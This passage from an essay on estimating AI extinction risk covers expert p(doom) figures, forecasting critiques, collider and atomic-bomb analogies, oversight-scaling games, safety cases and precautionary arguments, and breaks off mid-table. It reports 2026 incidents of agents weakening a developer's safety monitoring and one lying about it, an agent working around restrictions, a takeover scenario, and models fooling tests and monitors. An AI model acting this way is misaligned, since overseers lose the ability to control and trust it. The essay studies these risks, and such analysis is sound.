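These estimates include disasters short of extinction, such as one that killed a billion people and spared the rest, so the chance of sudden extinction must be lower. The 10% also applies only if progress is rapid, so an overall figure would have to account for how likely that is. The experts attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI in the rapid scenario. They thought smaller disasters were far more likely, and gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

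An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a mean probability of 5% in March 2026 for extinction or near-extinction by 2100. They attributed about 3 percentage points of that to AI.

Kauk put the general AI Impacts question to 241 language models in November 2026. Their median was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. The agreement is not good evidence that 10% is right, because the models learn from similar texts, including published surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk warns that AI systems may give users the impression of a consensus that people have never reached.

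### Statements by named experts

Christiano opened his Hinton Lectures on 9 November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He said the risk was hard to quantify but "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible, as Wells (2026) reported in *Driverless*. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that people can no longer stop them. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon afterwards, but he allows that humanity might survive one, so his estimate is not a 50% chance of extinction.

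A week later he told Patel that the risk of takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if companies went ahead at full speed without precautions. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI's board.

Other researchers had given figures in September, after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several. Hinton told the BBC that a 10% risk of human extinction seemed "a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives older figures from Bengio and from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's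 chief executive. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists LeCun's figure without dating his statement.

| Who | When | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | September 2026 | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | reportedly 70% |
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover within three years, at full speed | about 50% |
| Irving | 2026 | Extinction, no date given | about 50% |
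| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | Extinction within a decade | over 10% |
| Hinton | September 2026 | Extinction, no date given | about 10% |
| Bengio | 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | 20% |
| Amodei | by 2025 | Something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation | 10–25% |
| LeCun | by 2025 | Existential catastrophe | below 0.01% |

The same list gives 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and more than 95% for Yudkowsky. Such lists are popular, but they present estimates for different outcomes and periods as though they were comparable. Hinton's figure varies by source. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* gives it as 50%, *The AI Risk Spectrum* as 10–20%, and Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* as 20% for catastrophic harm within 20 years. In the last, Hinton adds that such numbers are "all just gut feelings".

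### The case against using these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, but argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of extinction by AI have no basis that a government could explain to the public. They argue that forecasters have no similar past events, reliable theory or good forecasting record to support such estimates.

An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, which statisticians call a reference class. Extinction by AI has no obvious reference class. Forecasters have tried the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution, but we can't infer from either whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Counting the deaths AI has caused so far doesn't help either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that the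 count would probably suggest a very low risk, but only from current AI.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past examples. Astronomers can work out the odds of a giant asteroid striking the Earth, which nobody has ever seen, from thousands of small impacts and the physics of large ones. For AI, some researchers have estimated how much computing power AGI would need by comparing it with the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor think the comparison is weak. It also provides no information about whether people could control AGI.

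That leaves the forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so she exaggerates every smaller risk, perhaps enormously. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, which rewards forecasters according to the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened, a floor of ε costs her only about ε² per forecast on average. Luck moves individual scores by about 0.3. To be reasonably sure of spotting her mistake, a judge would need roughly

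1/ε⁴ = 1/(0.01)⁴ = 100 million forecasts.

The number is so large partly because only one in a hundred of the events in this example is rare enough to reveal her error. Suppose she instead gave a 1% chance to each of 500 unrelated dangers whose true probability was one in a million. If her figures were right, the chance that none of the 500 would happen is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so if none did happen, that would be strong evidence against her figures. Forecasters can therefore test their judgement of rare events more easily than the example suggests, but they cannot show that skill at predicting, say, bank failures carries over to superintelligence.

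Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and in AI safety circles a high p(doom) can be a sign of commitment. The logarithmic rule also encourages caution, because a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. They acknowledge that other biases might lower the estimates, but set these aside. They think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict other people's freedom.

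### Replies

One reader of the essay replied that uncertainty also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restricting AI development was likely to *increase* existential risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they could know this.

Refusing to estimate is also a choice, because a government that waits for better evidence lets research continue in the meantime. Suppose a restriction would remove the whole risk of extinction at a cost equivalent to 8 million lives. By expected value it is worth imposing if the risk exceeds

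8 million / 8 billion = 0.1%.

A government that weighs the restriction's benefits and harms and rejects it is acting as if the risk were below 0.1%, even if no official states that figure. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the government has another reason to refuse, because it should not coerce people based on a guess. This is a serious argument about political legitimacy, but the companies are also guessing that the danger is small when they expose the public to it, and most of the public never agreed to that.

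Another reader pointed out a problem for both sides, which is that a forecast of extinction already includes a guess about how people will respond. If forecasters expect governments to intervene, their estimates will be lower, and if governments then do less because of those estimates, the estimates will be too low. Christiano avoids some of this confusion by giving separate estimates for development at full speed and for slowed development.

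Some analysts prefer not to rely on a single probability of extinction. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) accepts that expert guesses may be the best evidence available but recommends other ways for policymakers to handle uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible. Their critic objected that a policy should also work well if the risk is high.

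*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compared AI to electricity and the internet and rejected the view of it as a separate species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they think that people and organisations adapt slowly and that this, more than capability, will set the pace of change. In their first tests, AI agents could not yet do open-ended research, and expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote. They accept that slowing down can provide valuable time, but they want society to rely on many defences, above all resilience.

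Narayanan and Kapoor's disagreement with Christiano is now mainly about how much power a superintelligence could have without people's cooperation. If it could overwhelm every institution from inside a data centre, the slowness of hospitals and ministries would offer little protection, but if it needs people's cooperation to get anything done, there may be years to correct mistakes. A survey can't settle this. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism is a good reason not to treat 3% and 10% as measurably different, but it doesn't support an estimate near zero, which would also need evidence.

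### The misbehaving agents of 2026

Recent incidents provide another kind of evidence. In October 2026, OpenAI described AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) that had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. The same month, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

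These reports bear on the second step of the argument for extinction and, to some extent, the third. They show that training does not reliably produce systems that respect limits, and that agents can target a developer's monitoring. They do not show that the agents sought power or had any lasting aim of their own. OpenAI thought its agents might have been too persistent, though it had no satisfying explanation, and Anthropic called the impact of Claude's actions minimal. Dodging a restriction to finish a task requires far less capability than holding out against governments trying to shut the agent down.

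Christiano said the events of recent months were "roughly the things we might expect to see shortly before something really bad". In his scenario, a swarm of agents takes control of the company that built it, copies itself across the internet and eventually overthrows the US government. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, describes this scenario as a vastly larger version of a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

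How far the incidents should change anyone's estimate depends on how surprising they would be if AI were going to turn out safe. Suppose such incidents are twice as likely in a world heading for extinction as in one that is not. Someone who began at 5% should then move to

(0.05 × 2) / (0.05 × 2 + 0.95) ≈ 9.5%.

Someone who began with an estimate of 0.01% should raise it to about 0.02%, and someone who began at 50% should raise it to about 67%. A sceptic who expected clumsy, overeager agents in either case has no reason to change their estimate. The incidents can therefore make almost everyone more worried and still leave their estimates far apart.

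### Is it a small chance?

The estimates range from below 0.01% to 99.9%, a factor of about 10,000. Much of that spread would remain even if everyone answered the same question. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey did, and their answers ranged from 0% to 100%.

In everyday speech, "a small chance" fairly describes the superforecasters' 0.38% and perhaps the researchers' median of 5%, but not the views of Irving or Williams. Most of these figures are also not small in the sense that matters for Pascal's wager. Even 0.38% is 38 times Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, and at today's population it amounts to 30 million expected deaths. LeCun's figure is below Buffon's threshold, but someone who shares his view hardly needs a threshold to reject the case against AGI. At 0.01%, expected deaths among people now alive are at most 800,000, and a technology that cured even one major disease could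 save more lives than that.

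## What carries over from the collider to AI

At least half of the AI researchers who answered AI Impacts' general question put the risk at 5% or more. A 5% risk is 2.5 million times the bound of 2 in 100 million on the risk from ten years of collisions at RHIC. But physicists worked out that bound from supernovae, while the researchers gave their opinions. Some of the other differences between the cases make halting AI harder to justify than halting a collider.

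| | Collider | AI | Effect on the case for halting AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural experiment | Cosmic rays limit the risk | None | Stronger |
| Theory | Well tested, with gaps | None that researchers agree on | Stronger, but harder to put a number on |
| Smaller failures | None expected before a disaster | Frequent | Weaker |
| Decisions | One machine | Many developers, many models | Weaker for a single laboratory |
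| Benefits | Knowledge | Possibly health and wealth for billions | Weaker, if the loss is finite |
| Cost of abstaining | Lost knowledge | Possibly many lives | Weaker |
| Who could stop | CERN and its member states | No single body | Weaker |

### Evidence from nature and from theory

Cosmic rays have produced collisions similar to the LHC's for billions of years, but there is no comparable record for superintelligence. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* notes that no human has ever interacted with an intelligence more capable than all humans. The lack of a natural experiment means nobody can offer the kind of reassurance that physicists gave about the collider, although it doesn't make disaster more likely.

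A disaster at the LHC would also have required physics that most theorists thought false, such as black holes that never evaporate. An AI disaster would break no known law of physics, since it requires only a very capable system with the wrong goals. But without an agreed theory of intelligence, worried researchers are no better able to calculate the risk than confident ones. This uncertainty matters less to Leben, who needs only a plausible chance of disaster, than to anyone making the finite argument.

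### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb had a better theory than AI researchers have, but they couldn't test it safely. In 1942 Edward Teller asked a small group at Berkeley whether the bomb might set fire to the air. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough to fuse more nitrogen, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer was alarmed and took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, who later led the Manhattan Project's theorists, calculated that the reaction was "incredibly unlikely". Bethe described the episode to the journalist John Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

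Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a report dated August 1946, a year after Trinity, the first bomb test. They asked whether very hot air would gain energy from fusion faster than it lost it. The main loss is through radiation, which electrons give off as they swerve past nuclei. Air is so transparent to this radiation that it escapes instead of keeping the air hot.

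The three physicists exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure, assuming, for instance, that nitrogen nuclei fused whenever they met with enough energy. Even so, they found that "energy losses to radiation always overcompensate the gains" (abstract, reprinted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*). The margin was narrowest at about 100 billion degrees, where the losses were still 1.6 times the gains. To start a reaction, a bomb would have had to heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius to roughly that temperature, and the Trinity bomb was too weak by a factor of about 100 million. The physicists still ended their report by calling for more work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

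The story of Compton's threshold comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck about a conversation with him. According to Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. With 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of three in a million meant about 7,000 expected deaths.

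The evidence for this story is poor. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* notes that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, which raises doubts about how much of the interview took place. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". Time reported that he had been more careful soon after the war, when he told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". But AI Impacts thinks Compton probably did set the threshold, because he lived three more years without disputing Buck's account.

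The 1946 report gives another reason for doubt. It compares energy gained with energy lost and never states a probability, and that kind of calculation could not have produced "slightly less" than three in a million. If Compton had such a number, it must have expressed someone's confidence in the physics. Later writers have also changed the figure. Horgan gives one in three million, a ninth of Buck's figure, and a 2025 paper on AI gives three in 100,000, ten times Buck's.

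### A "Compton constant" for AI

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls the story about Compton "apocryphal" but uses his name for the probability that people will lose control of superintelligence, the "Compton constant". Max Tegmark, one of the paper's co-authors, wants AI companies to calculate it. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he said, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. He hopes that a method shared by several companies would create political pressure for safety rules.

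Other dangerous industries already have numerical limits on risk. In the United States, aircraft must have a fatality rate below 1 in 100,000 per flight hour, and nuclear reactors must keep the chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year. Engels and colleagues wanted to know whether anyone could produce comparable figures for AI oversight.

They set language models against each other in four games. In one, a model hides a fault in a computer program and another looks for it. In another, a model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company while a second model tries to stop it. The researchers rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means about ten wins for every loss. They then estimated how well a chain of overseers would do if each one vetted a slightly stronger system, which then became the next overseer. For a final system 400 points above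 the first overseer, the chain succeeded at these rates:

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Even the result for Debate is unimpressive, since a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time.

The overseers failed about 90% of the time in two of the games. PC Gamer reports that Tegmark's calculations made it 90% likely that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity, but Engels and colleagues don't present the failure rate as an estimate of the Compton constant, which they say would require more realistic tests. Their models played the villain only because a prompt told them to, and planning an escape in a story is much easier than carrying one out. Teller and his colleagues could calculate how fast hot air loses energy, but AI companies have no equivalent quantity to calculate.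 A rule that forced them to publish a number might produce little more than a precise-looking guess.

A single number would also be incomplete, because companies keep building new systems. If each one carries the same chance p of a permanent loss of control, the chance of still being in control after n systems is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If each new system carries an independent 1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one falls below one half after 69 systems, or after seven if the risk is 10%. *Forestalling Atmospheric Ignition* assumes that the atomic bomb was different because one explosion without catastrophe would settle the question for every later bomb. Even that was not obvious at the time, and in 1946 the physicist Percy Bridgman worried that the first underwater explosion might ignite the sea. With AI, the question arises again whenever a new model is substantially more capable than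 the last, because the safety of earlier models is only partial evidence about the next.

### A safety case that reports one in a million

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Researchers have outlined one for AI that might have harmful goals, based on monitoring and restrictions meant to work even if the AI tries to defeat them. But nobody has yet demonstrated such a case, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026).

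Suppose a company does produce one for a new model and puts the chance of extinction at one in a million. Ord and colleagues divide the soundness of such an argument into three requirements. The underlying theory must be adequate, the model must apply it adequately, and the calculations must be correct. If a reader gives these probabilities of 95%, 96% and 99%, the chance that the whole argument is sound is

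0.95 × 0.96 × 0.99 ≈ 0.90,

which leaves about a 10% chance of a flaw.

These invented figures may be generous. Ord and colleagues cite a sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which roughly 11% of statistical results contained errors. A theory can also omit something nobody suspects. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old, about a hundredth of its real age, partly because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet. Researchers know much less about how an AI forms its goals than Kelvin knew about heat.

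If the company's argument is flawed, the reader has to fall back on some other estimate. With the researchers' median of 5%, the formula for argument failure gives

P(X) = (10⁻⁶ × 0.9) + (0.05 × 0.1) ≈ 0.005.

The result is 0.5%, or 5,000 times the reported risk, and expected deaths rise from 8,000 to 40 million. But 5% is an estimate for all future AI, so the figure for a single model should usually be lower. The last column below uses 0.01%, which might suit a sceptic or someone considering just one model.

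| Chance that the safety case is flawed | Total risk if a flaw means 5% | Total risk if a flaw means 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 92,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 910,000 |

Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 5% if the safety case is flawed would have to be about 99.8% sure of the case before the total risk dropped below Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000. For the sceptic, allowing for a flaw adds little to the risk unless the safety case is quite likely to be wrong. As with the collider, most of the disagreement comes from different estimates of the chance of disaster if the case is flawed. An AI company would find a very low estimate harder to defend than a physicist would, because AI could cause a disaster without any unlikely physics.

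If two safety arguments are independent and each has a 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 1%. But a model that had learned to deceive its developers might pass its safety tests and also fool the system that monitors it, so an argument based on the tests and one based on the monitoring could fail together.

The correction matters much less when the reported risk is already 5%. Keep the 10% chance of a flaw, and suppose that a flaw would mean the true risk was twice as high:

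P(X) = (0.05 × 0.9) + (0.10 × 0.1) = 0.055.

The estimate rises from 5% to 5.5%. If a flaw meant that there was no risk, the estimate would fall to 4.5%. Expected deaths would be 440 million in the first case and 360 million in the second, instead of 400 million, and few people would change their minds about AI over the difference. Only someone who thought a flaw made extinction nearly certain would get a much higher figure, about 14.5%. By contrast, when the reported risk is one in a million, almost any mistake that matters will raise it, because it can hardly get any lower.

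People who think the risk is 5% therefore gain little from pointing out that experts make mistakes. But a company that reports a risk of one in a million has to show why its argument is unlikely to be mistaken.

### Smaller failures and the power to stop

Nobody expected the LHC to produce a slightly dangerous black hole before a catastrophic one, but AI systems already fail in smaller ways. Developers can study these failures and correct some of them. Ord and colleagues recommend testing a risk estimate against the smaller, more common disasters that it predicts. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, for example, thought AI more likely than not to cause a smaller disaster by 2050. If AI becomes far more capable and no such disaster occurs, their other forecasts will look less credible too.

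A complete halt would stop researchers from learning how more capable systems fail, which is a reason to continue, at least cautiously. But learning from failures works only while they remain small enough to survive. Engels and colleagues warn that people may get only one chance to control the first superhuman systems. A system that could recognise a test might also behave well until it no longer had to, which would make its record misleading.

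The larger benefits of AI can also justify more risk, provided the loss is finite. AI Impacts reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he might accept a risk of up to 2% if humanity would learn the answers to its greatest questions. That is nearly 7,000 times the limit Buck attributed to Compton, who feared that Germany would build the bomb first. Kent's limit for colliders is far lower, at 1 in 10¹⁵ a year, or 1 in 10²² if future lives count. Abstaining from AI might mean more deaths as well as less knowledge, whereas nobody seriously claimed that people would die without the LHC.

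CERN could have stopped the LHC by leaving it switched off, but no AI company can stop AI development alone, because its rivals would carry on. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says employees of the major Western AI laboratories have asked the US government to help them control the pace of progress.

Scientists have paused research together before. In 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked for a moratorium on certain experiments with recombinant DNA. Biologists disagreed about the danger, but they all complied, and a conference in 1975 allowed most of the work to resume under strict guidelines. Berg later said the scientists had overestimated the risks, though he still thought caution had been sensible given the lack of data. The National Institutes of Health could enforce the guidelines by making them a condition of funding. AI companies get most of their money from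 investors and customers, so a government would need another way to enforce a pause or guidelines.

### Would the same rule ban physics?

One objection to Rössler's case against the collider is that a rule strict enough to stop it would stop nearly everything else. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this objection in *Should We Ban Physics?* (2008), after someone at a conference on global catastrophic risks proposed a policy that Yudkowsky thought would forbid any experiment that created a new physical situation. Under such a policy, scientists could weigh a rock but couldn't purify radium, and they could X-ray the rock only if they proved that exactly similar X-rays hit rocks all the time. The policy would also forbid the LHC, because its collisions are similar but not identical to those of cosmic rays. The person who proposed the policy denied that it went so far.

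Yudkowsky's example is Marie Curie, who died from the effects of the radiation she studied. She could have avoided this only by staying away from anything new. Radiation therapy has since saved many cancer patients. He argued that a general ban would deprive humanity of all of physics and the Industrial Revolution.

One reader answered with a finite calculation. Suppose that all future science is worth a 10% chance of destroying the world, that physics is a tenth of science, and that the LHC would supply a hundredth of physics. The LHC would then justify a risk of up to

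0.10 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 1 in 10,000.

Another reader objected that a hundredth of the knowledge might have much less than a hundredth of the value. The inputs are guesses, and 10% is a very high figure to accept for science, but such a limit could rule out a dangerous experiment without banning every new one.

Yudkowsky's objection works against anyone who would halt AI research merely because nobody can prove it safe. A student who trains a small model on new data can't prove that it is safe either. Ord and colleagues reject the demand for such proof when it is applied to dropping a pencil. There is no plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause that disaster, and the two risks cancel out.

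Unlike with the pencil, researchers can describe how frontier AI might cause a catastrophe, and many consider this reasonably likely. Yudkowsky is far more worried about AI than about colliders. He ended his post by asking whether an intelligent species should stop doing novel physics between inventing transistors and building AI. A reader replied that, if Yudkowsky was right about AI, building a new kind of AI would be much more dangerous than creating new physical conditions.

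A halt could also be much narrower than a ban on physics, covering only the most capable new models and leaving people free to use existing ones or study small ones. But if future AI would make discoveries that people could not make without it, a permanent halt might do as much harm as Yudkowsky feared a ban on physics would.

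## Precaution and the risk of not building AI

A ban on AGI could lead to extinction if humanity later met a danger that only advanced AI could have averted. Leben rejects the case against AGI because of this possibility. Critics of the precautionary principle had already objected to bans in general on similar grounds, arguing that a precaution against one catastrophe may cause another.

### The parts of a precautionary principle

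People often sum up precaution as "better safe than sorry". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, regulators often disregarded dangers such as asbestos for lack of scientific proof, and the proof often came too late to prevent severe damage. In 1987 the countries around the North Sea adopted a version of the precautionary principle to control pollution. Kaivanto (2025) notes in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* that some interest groups invoke the precautionary principle in debates about AI, while others invoke a rival "Innovation Principle".

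The philosopher Neil Manson argued in 2002 that every version of the principle has three parts. A damage condition describes the harm, a knowledge condition sets how much evidence must link an activity to that harm, and a remedy specifies what to do when both conditions hold. Turner and Hartzell (2004) apply his analysis in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*. Here are two well-known versions and one that Manson constructed in order to criticise it:

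| Version | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration (1992) | Serious or irreversible damage | A threat, without full scientific certainty | Don't use the uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread Statement (1998) | Any harm to health or the environment | A threat, even if cause and effect are partly unproven | Take precautionary measures |
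| Manson's "catastrophe principle" | A catastrophe | Bare possibility | The proposed precaution, such as a ban |

Turner and Hartzell complain that "precautionary measures" could mean several things. People can abstain from an activity, make the harm less likely, limit the damage or repair it afterwards. With AGI, abstaining means not building it, while safety research is an attempt to make disaster less likely. Nobody could repair extinction. Someone who accepts the Wingspread Statement therefore has to explain why abstaining is a better precaution than safety research.

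The knowledge condition is just as hard to settle. Carter and Peterson, in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, imagine an experimental reactor that might melt down and kill either ten people or ten billion. It would be strange to demand equally good evidence in both cases before taking precautions. But if the evidence required falls as the harm grows, people who disagree about the harm will also disagree about the evidence required and will need another rule to decide whose assessment counts. If the harm is infinite, the evidence required could fall to almost nothing, which leads to the catastrophe principle.

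### Manson's objection

Under the catastrophe principle, the mere possibility that an activity will cause a catastrophe is enough to require a remedy. Pascal's wager has the same form, with unbelief as the activity, damnation as the catastrophe and faith as the remedy. But for all anyone knows, God rewards people who follow the evidence and punishes those who believe only to be safe. Manson argues that the catastrophe principle has the same weakness, because any precaution might cause a catastrophe of its own.

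In *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, Rendall (2017) discusses the example of a cut in greenhouse-gas emissions. The cut could conceivably cause a worldwide depression, bring militarist governments to power and end in nuclear war. This is far-fetched, but the catastrophe principle requires only that it be possible. The principle therefore requires both cutting emissions and not cutting them.

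By 2005, critics were using this objection against calls to halt AI research. A halt could also end in extinction, for example if governments went to war over a breach of the ban, or if a pandemic broke out that only AGI could have stopped. So a principle that requires a halt because disaster is merely possible also forbids the halt. A weaker principle like Rio's avoids this contradiction but gives a halt little support, because it only rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delaying precautions.

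The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made a similar charge against strong versions of the principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual reply, which is that most versions apply only to severe dangers, and that the risks of acting and of not acting are rarely equal. Based on this reply, the philosopher Daniel Steel has proposed that a precaution is acceptable only if the same version of the principle doesn't also recommend against it. Among the precautions that pass this test, people should choose the least burdensome. A version that requires only a bare possibility of harm fails the test. A version with a stricter knowledge condition could pass, but it would support a halt only if there were better evidence that AGI is dangerous than that doing without AGI is dangerous.

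### Leben's two catastrophes

Leben begins his own objection with Isaac Asimov's story *The Last Question* (1956). With the help of AI, humanity has spread across the universe, and the only remaining threat to its survival is heat death, when the universe will have no usable energy left. Leben asks whether our survival might also depend on superintelligence. If it does, and nobody builds it, the result is the same as if an AI had killed everyone.

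Leben calls extinction by AI "Catastrophe α" and extinction because we lack AI "Catastrophe β". Each must cross his plausibility threshold to count. Many philosophers add such a requirement to the precautionary principle, and Hopster lists several names for it, including Shue's "anti-paranoia requirement". Leben thinks Catastrophe β is well above the threshold, but he admits this is only his personal view.

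The table for the wager now has an infinite loss in both rows:

| | If the catastrophe happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Build AGI | Extinction by AI (−∞) | A finite gain |
| Do not build AGI | Extinction for want of AI (−∞) | Life as it is |

Leben argues that the two infinite losses cancel out, so the choice depends on the finite outcomes. He concludes that creating AI is "always a better choice for humans" because it could end poverty, disease, boredom and warfare.

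Leben compares this with nuclear weapons. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that nuclear deterrence had kept the peace between large states since 1945. If nothing else could keep that peace, a world without nuclear weapons would risk a different catastrophic war, and opponents of the weapons would have to take that risk into account. Leben doesn't defend Waltz's claim, which he calls extremely contentious. But Waltz could at least point to decades without a war between the great powers, while AGI has no similar record of preventing an extinction.

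### Why the losses do not cancel

Infinity minus infinity has no defined value. Suppose it were zero. Infinity plus 5 is still infinity, so subtracting infinity from it would have to give both zero and 5.

The finite gains don't survive the calculation either. Suppose there is a 10% chance of extinction by AI if people build AGI, and a 3% chance of extinction for want of AI if they don't. Leave aside any danger that AGI would not affect. If g is the finite gain and life as it is counts as 0, then

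expected utility of building = (0.10 × −∞) + (0.90 × g) = −∞

expected utility of not building = (0.03 × −∞) + (0.97 × 0) = −∞.

The two options tie, and ending disease would not change that. Leben can reach his conclusion only by removing the infinite losses before adding up the rest, and nothing in Pascal's reasoning allows that.

With a finite loss, the cancellation makes sense in one special case. Let L be the loss from extinction, a its probability if people build AGI and b its probability if they do not. The advantage of building is then

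(1 − a) × g − (a − b) × L.

When a and b are equal, L cancels out and the choice depends only on the gain. When they are 10% and 3%, the formula becomes 0.9g − 0.07L, so the case against building gets stronger as extinction gets worse. If L grows without limit, the best option is the one with the lower chance of extinction, as with Bartha's relative utilities.

The finite version depends on the size of the gain. If L is 8 billion lives, the extra 7 percentage points of risk adds 560 million expected deaths. To offset that, AGI would have to save about 622 million lives if it went well, because 0.9 × 622 million is roughly 560 million. The verdicts below assume that Leben's threshold is under 3%. The last column swaps the two risks.

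| Rule | 10% if built, 3% if not | 3% if built, 10% if not |
|---|---|---|
| Leben's cancellation | Build | Build |
| Lowest chance of extinction | Do not build | Build |
| Expected lives, if AGI would save 300 million | Do not build | Build |
| Expected lives, if AGI would save 1 billion | Build | Build |

Leben's rule would still favour building AGI if the risk of extinction were 90% with it and 3% without it. But if the threshold were 5% instead of 2%, the rule would ignore the risk of extinction from not having AI in the original example, and would forbid building AGI because of the possible infinite loss. The verdict therefore depends entirely on a threshold that Leben never specifies.

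Steel's test handles these numbers better. A principle that applied to any risk above 2% would forbid both building and not building, so it would fail. The lowest threshold that passes is just above 3%, and a principle with that threshold recommends against building. But his requirement to choose the least burdensome acceptable precaution could favour a delay or safety rules over a permanent ban, if either brought the risk below the threshold.

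### Choosing by regret

Leben's conclusion does follow from minimax regret, another rule for choosing without probabilities. Regret is the gap between the result of a choice and the best result any choice could have brought in the same circumstances. The rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

Let extinction have a utility of −1,000, life as it is 0 and a world improved by AGI 100. The regrets are then:

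| | AGI would destroy humanity | Humanity would die out without AGI | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build AGI | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Do not build AGI | 0 | 1,100 | 100 |

If people build AGI and it kills them, they end up 1,000 worse off than if they had left things as they were. If they don't build it and die out from something it would have prevented, they end up 1,100 worse off than in the improved world they could have had. Building AGI therefore has the smaller maximum regret, and this holds for any finite value of extinction as long as AGI would bring some benefit.

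This gives Leben a coherent argument, but a weak one. Someone who follows minimax regret would build AGI even if it were almost certain to kill everyone and the chance of catastrophe without it were one in a billion. The rule is meant for people who know nothing about the probabilities, not for someone who thinks one catastrophe is much more likely than the other.

### The falling pencil

Two remote risks can reasonably cancel each other out when nobody has reason to think either is greater, as Ord and colleagues argue in their example of the falling pencil.

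Rendall doubts that such risks balance exactly. He adapts an example from the philosopher Jon Elster, in which television signals might attract visitors from space who could destroy the Earth or save it from some other threat. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the two outcomes were equally likely, and someone who thought destruction very slightly more likely would have a reason to stop the broadcasts.

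How much this matters depends on whether the loss is finite. If broadcasting raised the chance of extinction by one in a trillion, the expected number of deaths among 8 billion people would be 0.008, which a broadcaster could fairly ignore. If extinction were an infinite loss, the same increase would outweigh everything else.

AGI is unlike the pencil because people can describe how building it, or not building it, might cause extinction. The two risks have different causes and different evidence, so there is no reason to expect them to be equal. Leben needs an estimate of the risk of not building AGI, and he doesn't offer one.

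### How dangerous is a world without AGI?

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the chance that each major danger would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years:

| Danger | Estimate |
|---|---|
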